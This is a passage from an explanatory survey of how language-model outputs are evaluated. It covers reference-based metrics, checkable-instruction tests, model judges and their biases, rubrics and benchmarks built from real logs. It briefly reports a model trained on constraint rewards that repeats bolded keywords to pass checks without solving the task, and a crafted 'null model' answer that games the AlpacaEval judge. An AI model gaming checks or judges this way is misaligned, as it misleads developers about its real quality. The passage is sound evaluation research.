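Artificial Analysis runs tests on some of the missing subjects but leaves them out of its combined score. Its multilingual test has about 400 multiple-choice questions in each of 16 languages, including English. Its closest test to everyday advice is probably HealthBench, which has 5,000 health conversations that each need a written reply. The firm removed GDPval-AA, its version of GDPval, from the index in version 5.0. Someone choosing a model for a clinic or for Swahili speakers can therefore find relevant scores, but only by checking the individual tests.

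Leaving everyday requests out of a ranking of leading models makes sense if those models handle them equally well. CritPt's hard subset omits 30 of the original 70 problems because seven leading models solved them on every attempt, and easy requests for advice might separate those models just as poorly. Artificial Analysis had results showing this for the CritPt problems, but the index doesn't test everyday advice, so it gives no evidence that leading models are equally good at it.

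## How well automatic text metrics match human judgement

A benchmark can have the right mix of tasks and still mislead if its metric gives worse answers higher scores. Older automatic metrics score written answers by comparing them with a stored reference. Researchers have compared these scores with human ratings of the same answers. How well the two agree depends on the task and on whether the aim is to compare models or grade a single answer.

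### From exact match to MAUVE

The simplest rule is exact match, which gives a point only if the answer is identical to a stored one. It suits tasks with one short answer, but it rejects correct answers that are formatted differently. In one *Super-NaturalInstructions* task, the valid answers are "A" and "B", and the instructions list "(A)" as a wrong answer because of the parentheses. Multiple-choice tests have the same problem when the model writes out its choice. Artificial Analysis uses a program to search the model's text for patterns indicating the chosen letter.

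BLEU, a metric from machine translation, gives partial credit for shared phrases. For each length n, it finds P_n, the share of the answer's n-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and then combines the shares:

BLEU-N = b × (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N)^(1/N)

The factor b lowers the score of answers shorter than the reference, and N is usually 4.

If the reference is "the meeting is moved to friday" and a model writes "the meeting is not moved to friday", six of the model's seven words and four of its six pairs of adjacent words occur in the reference, so BLEU-2 is √(6/7 × 4/6), or 0.76. None of its four-word sequences occur in the reference, so BLEU-4 is zero unless the evaluator adds a small correction, as most now do.

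ROUGE-L, a metric from summarization, uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest list of words that occur in both texts in the same order, with or without gaps:

F = 2 × LCS / (length of answer + length of reference)

The false sentence contains all six words of the reference in order, so it scores 2 × 6 / (7 + 6), or 0.92. An acceptable paraphrase, "we will now meet on friday instead", shares only "friday" with the reference and scores 2 × 1 / (7 + 6), or 0.15.

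| Answer | Exact match | BLEU-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| the meeting is not moved to friday (false) | 0 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| we will now meet on friday instead (acceptable) | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |

BERTScore is designed to give credit for paraphrases. The language model BERT turns each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the word's meaning in context. *Instructor-Worker Large Language Model System for Policy Recommendation* (2025), a study of air quality that uses the metric, describes how the score is calculated. Precision P is the average, over the answer's words, of each word's similarity to its closest match in the reference. Recall R is the average, over the reference's words, of each word's similarity to its closest match in the answer. The final score is 2PR / (P + R).

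BERTScore can give "rescheduled" credit for matching "moved", but negation remains a problem. If the six shared words matched perfectly and the best match for "not" scored 0.6, precision would be 6.6/7, recall would be 1, and the false sentence would score 0.97. The original paper, *BERTScore* (2019), reports that no configuration of the metric clearly outperforms the others.

MAUVE, which Seegmiller and Preum used to compare prompts, works on whole collections of text instead of matching each answer with a reference. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, designed it for open-ended text. A language model makes an embedding of every human and machine text, and a program sorts them all into clusters of similar texts. Let P(j) be the share of human texts in cluster j, and Q(j) the share of machine texts. The method compares each with a mixture of the two, R, using the Kullback–Leibler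 divergence:

KL(P|R) = Σ P(j) log[P(j) / R(j)]

KL(P|R) is large if the model fails to produce kinds of text that people write. KL(Q|R) is large if the model often produces text that people rarely write, such as endless repetition. Changing the proportions of P and Q in the mixture R traces a curve of the trade-off between these two errors, and the area under the curve is the MAUVE score. The score is 1 if P and Q are identical.

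Pillutla and colleagues found that MAUVE, which compares a set of machine-written texts with a set of human-written ones, agreed with human ratings better than earlier measures of the same kind. But it can't grade a single answer. If an evaluator compared only the answers, shuffling them among the prompts would leave the score unchanged, even if a tenant's question about heating were now paired with a recipe. Pillutla and colleagues embedded each text together with its prompt, which would expose some of these mismatches.

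### What happened when people rated the same answers

Conversation is hard to score with reference-based metrics because good replies vary so much. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of someone who suggests seeing a film. The reference reply declines and the model's reply accepts. Both are reasonable, but the model's reply gets a BLEU score of 0.

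The researchers took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from technical-help chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation had five candidate replies: one written by a person, one drawn at random and three from dialogue programs. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated the replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers excluded two volunteers whose ratings agreed poorly with the others'.

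On Twitter, BLEU-2 had the highest rank correlation with the ratings, at 0.36, while ROUGE-L's was 0.12, too low to distinguish from chance. On Ubuntu, no metric had a significant correlation. Disagreement among the raters can't explain these poor results, because when the researchers split the raters into two random groups, the groups' ratings had a correlation of about 0.95. The sample was small, though, at 100 replies per source.

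The metrics might match human judgement better on a task with less room for variation. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) tested 21 metrics on one such task, turning data about a restaurant or hotel, such as its type and price range, into a sentence. The test used 2,460 outputs from three systems and three datasets. Three paid online workers rated each output for informativeness, naturalness and quality.

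The highest positive correlation with human ratings for any metric, on any combination of system and dataset, was 0.33, achieved by counting the words in the sentence. The best result for BLEU was 0.30. The metrics were better at detecting bad sentences. Correlations for the word-based metrics ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 among outputs that people rated as uninformative, but barely reached 0.2 among average and good ones. People rated 79% of the outputs as good on informativeness, so the weaker correlations applied to most of the outputs.

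Longer answers leave more room for variation. ELI5 is a dataset of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, such as how jellyfish function without brains. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) presented a system that led the public ELI5 leaderboard, then tested whether ROUGE-L scores were a meaningful measure of answer quality. The scores below are out of 100.

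| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| RAG, an earlier question-answering system | 16.1 |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 |

Copying the question beat a real system because the question contains names and terms that good answers also use, and because longer outputs tend to score higher. When volunteers compared the new system's answers with the human ones, they preferred the human answers 68% of the time and the system's 14%. The volunteers were mostly computer science graduate students who often didn't know the subject, so they may have missed factual errors, but that is unlikely to explain such a large preference. The score for human answers may be a little low, because people on Reddit can read earlier answers and may deliberately add something different.

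The most important result for instruction-following models comes from *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022), which compared summaries from an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 with those from T0 and from BRIO, a model trained specifically on news summaries. Three people chose the best and worst summaries for each of 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles. The researchers calculated ROUGE-L separately, on 500 older articles from each of the standard test sets.

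| Model | CNN: chosen as best | CNN: ROUGE-L | BBC: chosen as best | BBC: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 58% | 24.7 | 57% | 20.6 |
| BRIO | 36% | 31.4 | 20% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 28.5 | 30% | 35.8 |

People chose GPT-3's summaries most often, but ROUGE-L ranked them last by a wide margin. Earlier research had suggested that a difference of five or more ROUGE points usually reflected a real human preference. Here GPT-3 scored nearly seven points below BRIO on CNN and more than 20 points below it on the BBC, even though people preferred GPT-3. BLEU also ranked GPT-3 last on both datasets, and BERTScore was no better at identifying it as the favourite.

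BRIO had learned to imitate the reference summaries, whereas GPT-3, as far as the researchers knew, had not trained on these datasets. T0's results support this explanation. It beat GPT-3 on ROUGE-L for the three datasets it had trained on and lost on the fourth, which it hadn't. The references were also poor summaries. In the BBC dataset, the "summary" is the article's first sentence, which the dataset's creators removed from the text.

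Raters often disagreed, and GPT-3 was the unanimous choice of all three for fewer than 30% of the articles. Someone who wants dense, specific summaries might reasonably prefer BRIO's. But a developer who relied on ROUGE-L would have rejected the model that most people preferred.

More references would give an acceptable answer more chances to match. *Abstractive and mixed summarization for long-single documents* (2020) notes that the designers of summarization metrics expected several references per text, while common datasets supply only one. But no list of references could cover every good answer to an open-ended request, such as writing a letter to a landlord. *A Survey of Evaluation Metrics Used for NLG Systems* (2020) adds that most metrics are context-free, meaning they ignore the prompt or source text. Such a metric can't recognise a good answer that takes a different approach from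 the reference.

### Ranking systems and grading single answers

A metric that grades single answers badly can still rank systems correctly, because random errors tend to cancel out over many answers. Suppose a metric's score is the answer's true quality plus random error, and the error has three times the standard deviation of quality. The correlation between score and quality is then 1 / √(1 + 3²), or 0.32, about as high as the best in Novikova and colleagues' study. If model A's answers are better than model B's by half a standard deviation of quality on average, A gets the higher score on a single prompt only about 54% of the time, but its average score over 1,000 prompts is higher more than 99.9% of the time.

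Averaging doesn't remove an error that always favours the same model. If A is better by half a standard deviation of quality, but the metric overrates each of B's answers by one standard deviation because B writes in the style of the references, B will lead by half a standard deviation. Averaging over 1,000 prompts then makes the wrong ranking almost certain. This probably happened with GPT-3 and BRIO.

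The strongest evidence for ROUGE-L comes from *Super-NaturalInstructions*, which used it to combine results from very different tasks. Wang and colleagues asked paid online workers whether each system's answers were at least as good as the reference answers. Across systems, the share of answers that passed correlated with ROUGE-L at 0.998. On classification tasks, ROUGE-L correlated with accuracy at 0.970.

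These results justify using ROUGE-L to compare those systems on that benchmark, but they are much weaker evidence that it works for open-ended requests. Six of the 12 test task categories require short answers that exact match can score, and when the reference answer is one word, ROUGE-L gives a one-word answer 1 or 0, just as exact match does. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the collection leans towards short outputs. The systems were also easier to rank because they differed greatly in skill, with the language models in the main comparison scoring from about 30 to 62.

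They also name tasks on which ROUGE-L fails. In rewriting and error correction, a model can get a high score by copying the input, because the correct output uses most of the same words. A model that returned the tenant's angry draft unchanged could get a high score if the reference were a calmer version that kept most of the wording.

Novikova and colleagues also concluded that metrics are reliable for comparing systems but not for grading sentences. Their evidence that metrics can reliably compare systems is thin, since it rests on one pair of systems in each of three datasets. In all three, the word-overlap metrics gave higher scores to the system that people rated more informative. In two of them, however, that system had the lower average rating for overall quality, although the differences in rating were small.

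A metric therefore needs checking on the kind of task and model it will score. Liu and colleagues recommend against using a metric on a new task before comparing it with human judgements on that task. By that standard, the air-quality study's claim that BERTScore correlates highly with human judgement is too general to justify using it to score policy advice.

### Instructions that a program can check

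Another approach is to check whether the answer follows explicit instructions, instead of comparing it with a reference. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, which has 541 prompts and 25 types of instruction that a short program can verify. Examples include writing at least 400 words, using a keyword three times, avoiding commas and answering in capital letters. IFEval excludes instructions such as "write with a funny tone" because people can disagree about whether an answer follows them.

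Even these checks can misjudge an answer. If a prompt asks for an email that ends "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts the sentence in bold, a literal check fails because of the formatting marks. IFEval therefore reports both a strict score and a loose one. The loose check accepts an answer if it passes as written or with any combination of its formatting marks, first line and last line removed. This can create false passes, such as when removing a line brings an answer under its word limit.

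In 2023, GPT-4 followed 83.6% of the individual instructions on the strict check, and every instruction in 76.9% of prompts. These figures are easy to reproduce and don't depend on a grader's taste, but they cover only part of each request. For example, one prompt is a question about who built the first artificial ice rink, with a limit of 487 words. The program checks only the length, so an answer within the limit passes even if it names the wrong person.

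By 2025, some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained models on the benchmark's 25 instruction types. At least one developer, Nvidia, had described making training examples from IFEval's categories in its technical report for Nemotron-4.

Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which adds 58 new constraints to unreleased real user prompts from WildChat. One constraint requires two statements for every question in the answer. Leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. The researchers attribute the drop from IFEval to overfitting, meaning the models had learned IFEval's particular instructions rather than a general skill. But they also deliberately chose difficult constraints, so the drop alone doesn't show how much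 is due to overfitting and how much to difficulty.

The training experiments are better evidence. In one, a model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than a model trained on that range. The skill therefore depended partly on the limits used in training.

IFBench soon stopped separating the leading models well enough for Artificial Analysis (2026), which removed it from its Intelligence Index in June 2026 "due to saturation". The firm still runs it on new models and reports the results separately.

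Pyatkin and colleagues had shown that reinforcement learning can raise the scores. They published 29 further constraints for training, with programs to check them, and used the results of the checks as rewards. These constraints don't overlap with IFBench's, so a developer can train a model in the skill without exposing it to the test. *LIFT* (2026), which introduces a newer test of this kind, also describes using its checkers as rewards. It is unclear how much of the later rise in scores came from such training and how much from general improvements in models.

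### Whether the scores carry over to realistic requests

Pyatkin and colleagues found that a model can get better at meeting checkable constraints while its answers get worse. They used their method to train an eight-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an openly released model, and also scored it on AlpacaEval 2, in which a model judge compares answers to general requests.

| Training | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
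|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Rewards for meeting constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| The same, plus a reward for general quality | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The AlpacaEval score fell by more than a third after the training, though the paper describes the training as slightly harmful to other evaluations. In a separate check, GPT-4.1 graded answers against the prompts with the constraints removed and also rated the answers from before the training higher.

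In one example, a model is given a prompt to work out how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, using at least 972 words, several keywords and some highlighted text. The model repeats "call", "implement", "physical", "shoulder" and "interview" in bold, over and over, and never works out the price. A developer looking only at the constraint checks could count this response as a success.

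To reduce the problem, the researchers adjusted the reward for answers that met the constraints. They added 1 if a reward model also rated the answer above a threshold, and subtracted 0.5 if it didn't. This recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval but erased most of the gain on IFBench.

The two kinds of score can also diverge in the other direction. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) tested ways of selecting a smaller, better set of training examples. Selection improved results on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but models trained on the full set did best on IFEval.

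Realistic instructions are also longer and more varied. *SEIF* (2026) describes AgentIF, a test with 707 instructions from 50 real AI agent applications. The instructions cover things such as tool use and what to do under certain conditions. They average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints each, while IFEval prompts have one to three constraints. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that many constraints people set are hard to check, and that their own can seem contrived.

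Newer tests therefore combine checkable and open-ended requirements. InFoBench, as *LIFT* describes it, breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 yes/no requirements, some of them about content. *ComplexIF* (2026) uses programs to check format constraints and a model judge to assess open-ended requirements. It recommends using the judge's scores mainly to rank models and interpreting their absolute values cautiously.

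## How well language models judge other models' answers

A program can check that a tenant's letter is under 200 words, but not that it is firm without being rude. A model judge can attempt to assess this because it reads the letter together with the request and doesn't need a stored reference answer. The quality of its verdicts varies a lot with the kind of work being judged.

### From a prompt to a score

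The evaluator sends a prompt to the model under test, then gives the judge model the prompt, the answer and a grading instruction. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual forms. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two models' answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, the judge marks one answer, for example 7 out of 10. Comparing every pair takes many judgments, since 10 models make 45 pairs and 100 models make 4,950. Single-answer grading takes fewer, but the marks may shift when the evaluator changes the judge.

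If every model faces the same opponent, the evaluator can report a win rate. If opponents vary, the evaluator usually gives each model a rating and converts the difference between two models' ratings into a win probability, using the same formula that OpenAI's reward model applied to the scores of two answers. The evaluator chooses the ratings that make the observed verdicts most probable. Elo ratings work the same way on a larger scale, where a 100-point lead means an expected win rate of about 64%.

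### MT-Bench and the known biases

MT-Bench, a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, role play and coding. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on which answers were better.

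On the opening turns, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties, including cases in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. These exclusions removed more than a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%, compared with 33% for guessing. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones, so it was least reliable in the close comparisons that developers most need help with.

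Zheng and colleagues also tested whether the order of the answers affects the verdict. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed each judge the pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases and otherwise mostly chose whichever answer came first. Claude v1 was consistent in only 24%. The paired answers were often about equally good, so the test probably overstates the bias. Evaluators can easily reduce it by running both orders and counting a changed verdict as a tie, or by randomising the order.

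One test for length bias used 23 answers that contained a list, adding a reworded copy of the list before the original. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 preferred the padded answer 91% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-4. GPT-4 could also be misled by the answer it was grading, and accepted wrong answers to mathematics questions in 14 of 20 trials, including one to a problem it could solve on its own. Having GPT-4 solve each problem first and then grade with its solution in view reduced the failures to three.

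The evidence on self-preference was less clear. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people gave it, and Claude v1 gave itself one 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers left the question open. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes later work that found judges recognise and favour their own text, and linked this to how familiar the text is to the judge. If familiarity is the cause, a judge may also favour another model that has learned to write like it.

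### AlpacaEval and the length correction

AlpacaEval is a quick pairwise test for use while a model is in development. Its prompts come from Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, who wanted a test that resembled what people typed into a public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. They couldn't publish the demo's prompts for privacy reasons, so they combined 805 prompts from five public test sets:

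| Source | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 252 |
| Open Assistant | 188 |
| Koala | 156 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness data | 129 |
| Vicuna | 80 |

Prompts from a research demo were used to guide the mix of evaluation prompts, and the two sets ranked models similarly. The evaluation therefore targets a narrow group, the visitors to that one demo. The prompts are simple, such as a request for toys that encourage imaginative play.

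In version 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the opponent. For each prompt x, the judge gives the probability f(x) that the tested model's answer is better, and the win rate is the average:

win rate = 100 × [f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(x₈₀₅)] / 805

The documentation for AlpacaEval compares possible judges with crowd workers, four of whom voted on each of about 650 prompts. An earlier GPT-4 judge matched the workers' majority 69.2% of the time, while a single worker matched the majority of the other three 65.7% of the time. A rule that always picks the longer answer scored 62.2%, but its ranking of nine models had a correlation of only 0.27 with the workers' ranking, against 0.97 for the GPT-4 judge. Nine models is a small sample, but the contrast shows that a judge that ignores quality can still agree with people on single answers nearly as often as another person does.

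Developers could exploit the preference for length. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell from 50% to 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = logistic[a + φ tanh(d / s) + cγ_x]

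The logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a probability. The term a is the tested model's general advantage over the opponent, d is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of such differences. The coefficient φ measures how much length sways the judge, and tanh flattens the effect so that each extra sentence counts for less than the one before. The term γ_x is the difficulty of prompt x, and c is how much that difficulty affects the model relative to its opponent.

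The length-controlled win rate is the regression's average prediction with the length difference d set to zero. Suppose a is −0.5, φ is 1, the tested model's answer is one standard deviation longer, and difficulty has no effect. The predicted win rate is logistic(−0.5 + 0.76), or about 56%. At equal length it is logistic(−0.5), or about 38%, so the model leads only because its answer is longer.

A developer might game the length correction by truncating the answers a model did badly on, so that the regression would attribute their low scores to length. Dubois and colleagues limited this by penalising large values of φ, the regression's coefficient for length. They also estimated the prompt difficulties once and then fitted each model separately, so adding a new model to the leaderboard doesn't change the old scores.

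With the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% across the concise and detailed instructions. An older GPT-4 with short answers rose 20 places on the leaderboard, while openly released models trained with RLHF fell the most. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's visitor votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement is probably real, though it just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The models' wide range of skill also raises both correlations, as it did for ROUGE-L on *Super-NaturalInstructions*.

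The length correction treats the whole effect of length as judge bias, so it underrates a model whose answers are longer because they include useful details, such as the dates and legal remedy that a tenant needs in a letter.

Features besides length can also sway a judge. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) tested a "null model" that gave the same irrelevant answer to every prompt. That answer, crafted to fool the judge, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval. Ordinary models don't write such text, so the result doesn't make every AlpacaEval ranking worthless. But a milder form of the same effect could easily produce a gain of two or three points, especially when a developer has trained the model on a judge's preferences. A gain that small could also be due to chance, since standard errors on AlpacaEval's leaderboard are as high as 1.7 points, giving a margin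 of error of about three points.

### Rubrics

A rubric replaces the general question of which answer is better with a list of narrower questions. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from HealthBench, OpenAI's test built from health conversations. A clinician describes a patient with haemophilia who has a joint bleed that won't stop and whose blood pressure is falling despite treatment with clotting factor.

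| Criterion | Points | Met by the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Says within the first two sentences to call for emergency help | +10 | No |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes |
| Gives specific doses of clotting factor | +8 | No |

The score is the total divided by the sum of the available positive points, with negative results set to zero. This answer scores 0 because (−10 + 7) / 25 is negative. With an immediate call for help, it would have scored 17 / 25, or 0.68. Points earned elsewhere can still offset a dangerous omission, so an answer that gave the fluids and the doses but never mentioned emergency help would score 5 / 25, or 0.2.

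HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote them. GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion. OpenAI checked these decisions against physicians' own, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the check on a sample of 3,000 graded answers. It used macro-F1, which averages how accurately a grader identifies met and unmet criteria. A perfect grader scores 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, compared with 0.681 for the physicians against each other.

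The check covers only 34 criteria that many conversations share, so the physicians' labels don't show how well GPT-4.1 grades criteria specific to one conversation, like the one about clotting-factor doses. When Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench to grade Google's AI-written search summaries, 85% of the criteria they needed were of this specific kind.

*MeditronFO* (2026) used Gemma-4-31B to grade HealthBench answers. On the criteria shared across conversations, Gemma did about as well as the physicians, scoring 0.698 to their 0.672. But it was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the conversation-specific criteria, so switching graders could raise a model's score even if its answers stayed the same, and HealthBench scores are comparable only when the same grader produced them.

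A rubric also depends on what its writers thought to include. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians wrote and weighted criteria without giving a transparent reason for ranking one above another. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes Zou and Xu's argument that the problem is worse in creative work, where a piece can succeed in a way that no one anticipated. Rubrics seem best suited to work for which experts can say beforehand what a competent answer must contain, which is mostly true of the tenant's letter but not of a poem.

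### Panels of judges

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed using a panel of different models in place of one judge. Artificial Analysis now does this for long pieces of work. In GDPval-AA, a judge receives the task, the source files and the finished files from two unnamed models. The firm draws the judge for each comparison from a panel of three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and turns the verdicts into Elo ratings.

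Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test from Artificial Analysis, has 120 tasks that call for documents such as memos and deposition summaries. Each rubric has between 44 and 90 pass/fail criteria, and all three judges on the panel grade every criterion. Artificial Analysis checked this panel for self-preference and found very little.

Averaging scores from a panel of judge models dilutes a bias that only one judge has, but not a bias they all share. If one judge in three adds nine points to its own developer's models, that raises their average score by three points, whereas if all three add nine points for a polished layout, the average rises by the full nine.

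Even a thorough rubric can miss invented facts, because its writers can't list every false statement a model might make. Legal experts told Harvey, the company behind the tasks, that such inventions often decided which of two otherwise complete documents they preferred. The test has a separate check for them. One judge lists statements that contradict the source files or have no basis in them, and another re-examines each one. A single serious invention reduces the task's score to zero. But the check doesn't cover citations of statutes or case law, so it alone wouldn't catch a letter's reliance on a nonexistent housing act.

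### Agreement with experts by type of task

Recent studies find high agreement between human and model judges when they apply a definite standard. *HealthAdminBench* (2026) asked people and GPT-5.4 whether an agent had completed steps in healthcare administration. *LexPilot* (2026) had legal experts and DeepSeek-R1 label consultations on Chinese civil cases, for example by whether the client had left out a necessary detail.

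Experts agree less on questions of quality, both with each other and with judges. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several judges scored 72 research ideas for qualities such as novelty and importance. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) asked which of two AI-written research reports was better.

| Study | Judge | Judge with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HealthAdminBench* | GPT-5.4 | 93.3% | 93.3% |
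| *LexPilot* | DeepSeek-R1 | 92.7% | 95.3% |
| *InsightPro* | GPT-6 Astra | 0.59 (correlation) | 0.57 (correlation) |
| *The Alien Space of Science* | GPT-5.5 | 68% | 58% |

The last row is based on only ten pairs of reports and has a margin of error of more than ten points. In *InsightPro*, agreement was 0.43 for the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B and higher for stronger judges, so results from older judges may understate what current ones can do.

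Language models are persistently weak at judging factual accuracy. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a model judge agreed with the researchers on 102 of 105 labels (97%) for whether a response described its material faithfully, but it had called every response faithful and so missed all three inaccuracies. In *AppellateGen* (2026), a test of writing appeal judgments, a model judge's scores had a correlation of 0.77 with legal experts' scores for consistency of the verdict, but only 0.45 for consistency with the facts.

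Judges can also fail on specialist questions. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) gave judges the same blinded pairs of answers that clinical specialists had compared. The judges generally agreed with the specialists on which model was best, but differed on the rest of the ranking and reported more lopsided wins. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers so strongly that its ratings had an average correlation of −0.2 with the specialists'. Artificial Analysis's finding of little self-preference in one panel therefore may not hold for other judges or tasks.

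Language models have given some of their worst results as judges on creative writing. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested 14 models on pairs of stories, poems and other pieces, and the models picked the one people preferred 53.9% of the time, barely better than chance. Disagreement among people probably doesn't explain the low score, since at least two of three trained evaluators had to agree on each pair, according to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses some of the pairs. The two pieces in each pair also had similar lengths and no grammatical or factual errors, so the models couldn't rely on length or errors, as they usually do.

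These judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. Judges could already assess some aspects of creative writing. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a judge's scores for a text's novelty helped predict expert writers' preferences, but its scores for whether expressions worked in context matched only crowd workers' preferences.

Many published uses of judges have weaker support than any of these. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covers 49 healthcare studies, 13 of which used no human expert to check the judge.

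### Is it enough to match human noise?

Disagreement among people limits how well any judge can score. If one of two answers is better and each expert independently recognises it 80% of the time, two experts would agree in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2²), and even a perfect judge would agree with a given expert in only 80%. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled each item, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of them. The paper's judge did best on those items and did worse as agreement among the people fell.

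Defenders of model judges argue that a judge only needs to agree with people as well as people agree with each other. It would then be as useful as one more human grader, and far cheaper. By AlpacaEval's figures, 1,000 verdicts cost $300 from crowd workers and under $14 from the GPT-4 judge. Human evaluations are useful even though individual graders are noisy, because the noise averages out over many prompts.

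A language model judge's errors are often systematic rather than random. AlpacaEval's documentation reports that a single crowd worker differed from the majority of the others 34.3% of the time. Hiring more workers reduces the effect of those differences. The GPT-4 judge varied much less from run to run, at 14.6%, but its most frequent verdict still differed from the workers' most frequent verdict on 28.4% of prompts. The true rate of disagreement is probably somewhat lower, because four votes are too few to establish what most people would prefer. The remaining disagreement is a consistent difference in taste, which running the judge again won't remove.

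Such a difference does little harm if it affects all models equally, but if it favours one model's style, it can determine the result no matter how many prompts the test has. This probably happened with BRIO, because ROUGE-L gives higher scores to summaries written like the reference summaries.

The usual comparison with human agreement can also make a judge look better than it is. Researchers often combine several people's ratings into one label and measure the judge against that. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which studied judges of software tasks such as summarising code, found that this often makes the judges appear to match or surpass people when the raters disagree. One reason is that a combined label is less noisy than one person's opinion, so the fair comparison is between how well the judge and another person match the same label.

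It also matters which human raters a judge model agrees with. The AlpacaEval documentation warns that crowd workers often favour style over factual accuracy. A judge that matched them perfectly would often prefer a well-written letter that cites an invented statute to a plainer, accurate one.

The reply is therefore convincing for ranking models that differ clearly on everyday requests, and for tasks with definite criteria. It is much weaker for a gain of a few points, a model from the judge's own family, or answers whose main risk is a false statement. An evaluator can test which case applies by having qualified people grade a sample of both models' answers and checking whether the judge's mistakes favour one model, which an overall agreement rate can't show.

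## Tests built from real requests and from users' votes

Model judges can grade responses without stored answers, so test designers can take prompts from logs of real conversations. But raw logs make poor tests because they contain greetings, near-identical questions, private details and many requests that every model handles well. Designers therefore filter the logs, which changes what the test represents.

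### From raw logs to a test set

*WildBench* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2024) starts from the million conversations in WildChat. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) builds Arena-Hard from prompts that people typed into the voting site Chatbot Arena.

| Step | WildBench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 1 million conversations | 200,000 prompts |
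| Unsafe or private material | Drop toxic conversations | Drop personal information and offensive content |
| Language and length | English; 10 to 3,000 tokens; at most five turns | English; one turn |
| Duplicates | Drop near-duplicates; keep one conversation per device | Drop duplicates |
| Difficulty | Drop tasks that three models all rate as easy or very easy | Keep prompts with at least six of seven qualities |
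| Balance | Sample 1,500 tasks to match WildChat's mix of task types | Take two prompts from each of 250 topics |
| Final size | 1,024, after people removed nonsensical tasks | 500 |

WildBench keeps about one conversation in 1,000, and Arena-Hard about one prompt in 400. Even an unfiltered sample would represent only the visitors to these free research services. Dropping toxic conversations makes the rest easier to publish, but it could exclude a request from a tenant who pastes in a landlord's abusive message. The English-only rule excludes the main languages of more than half of ChatGPT's active users.

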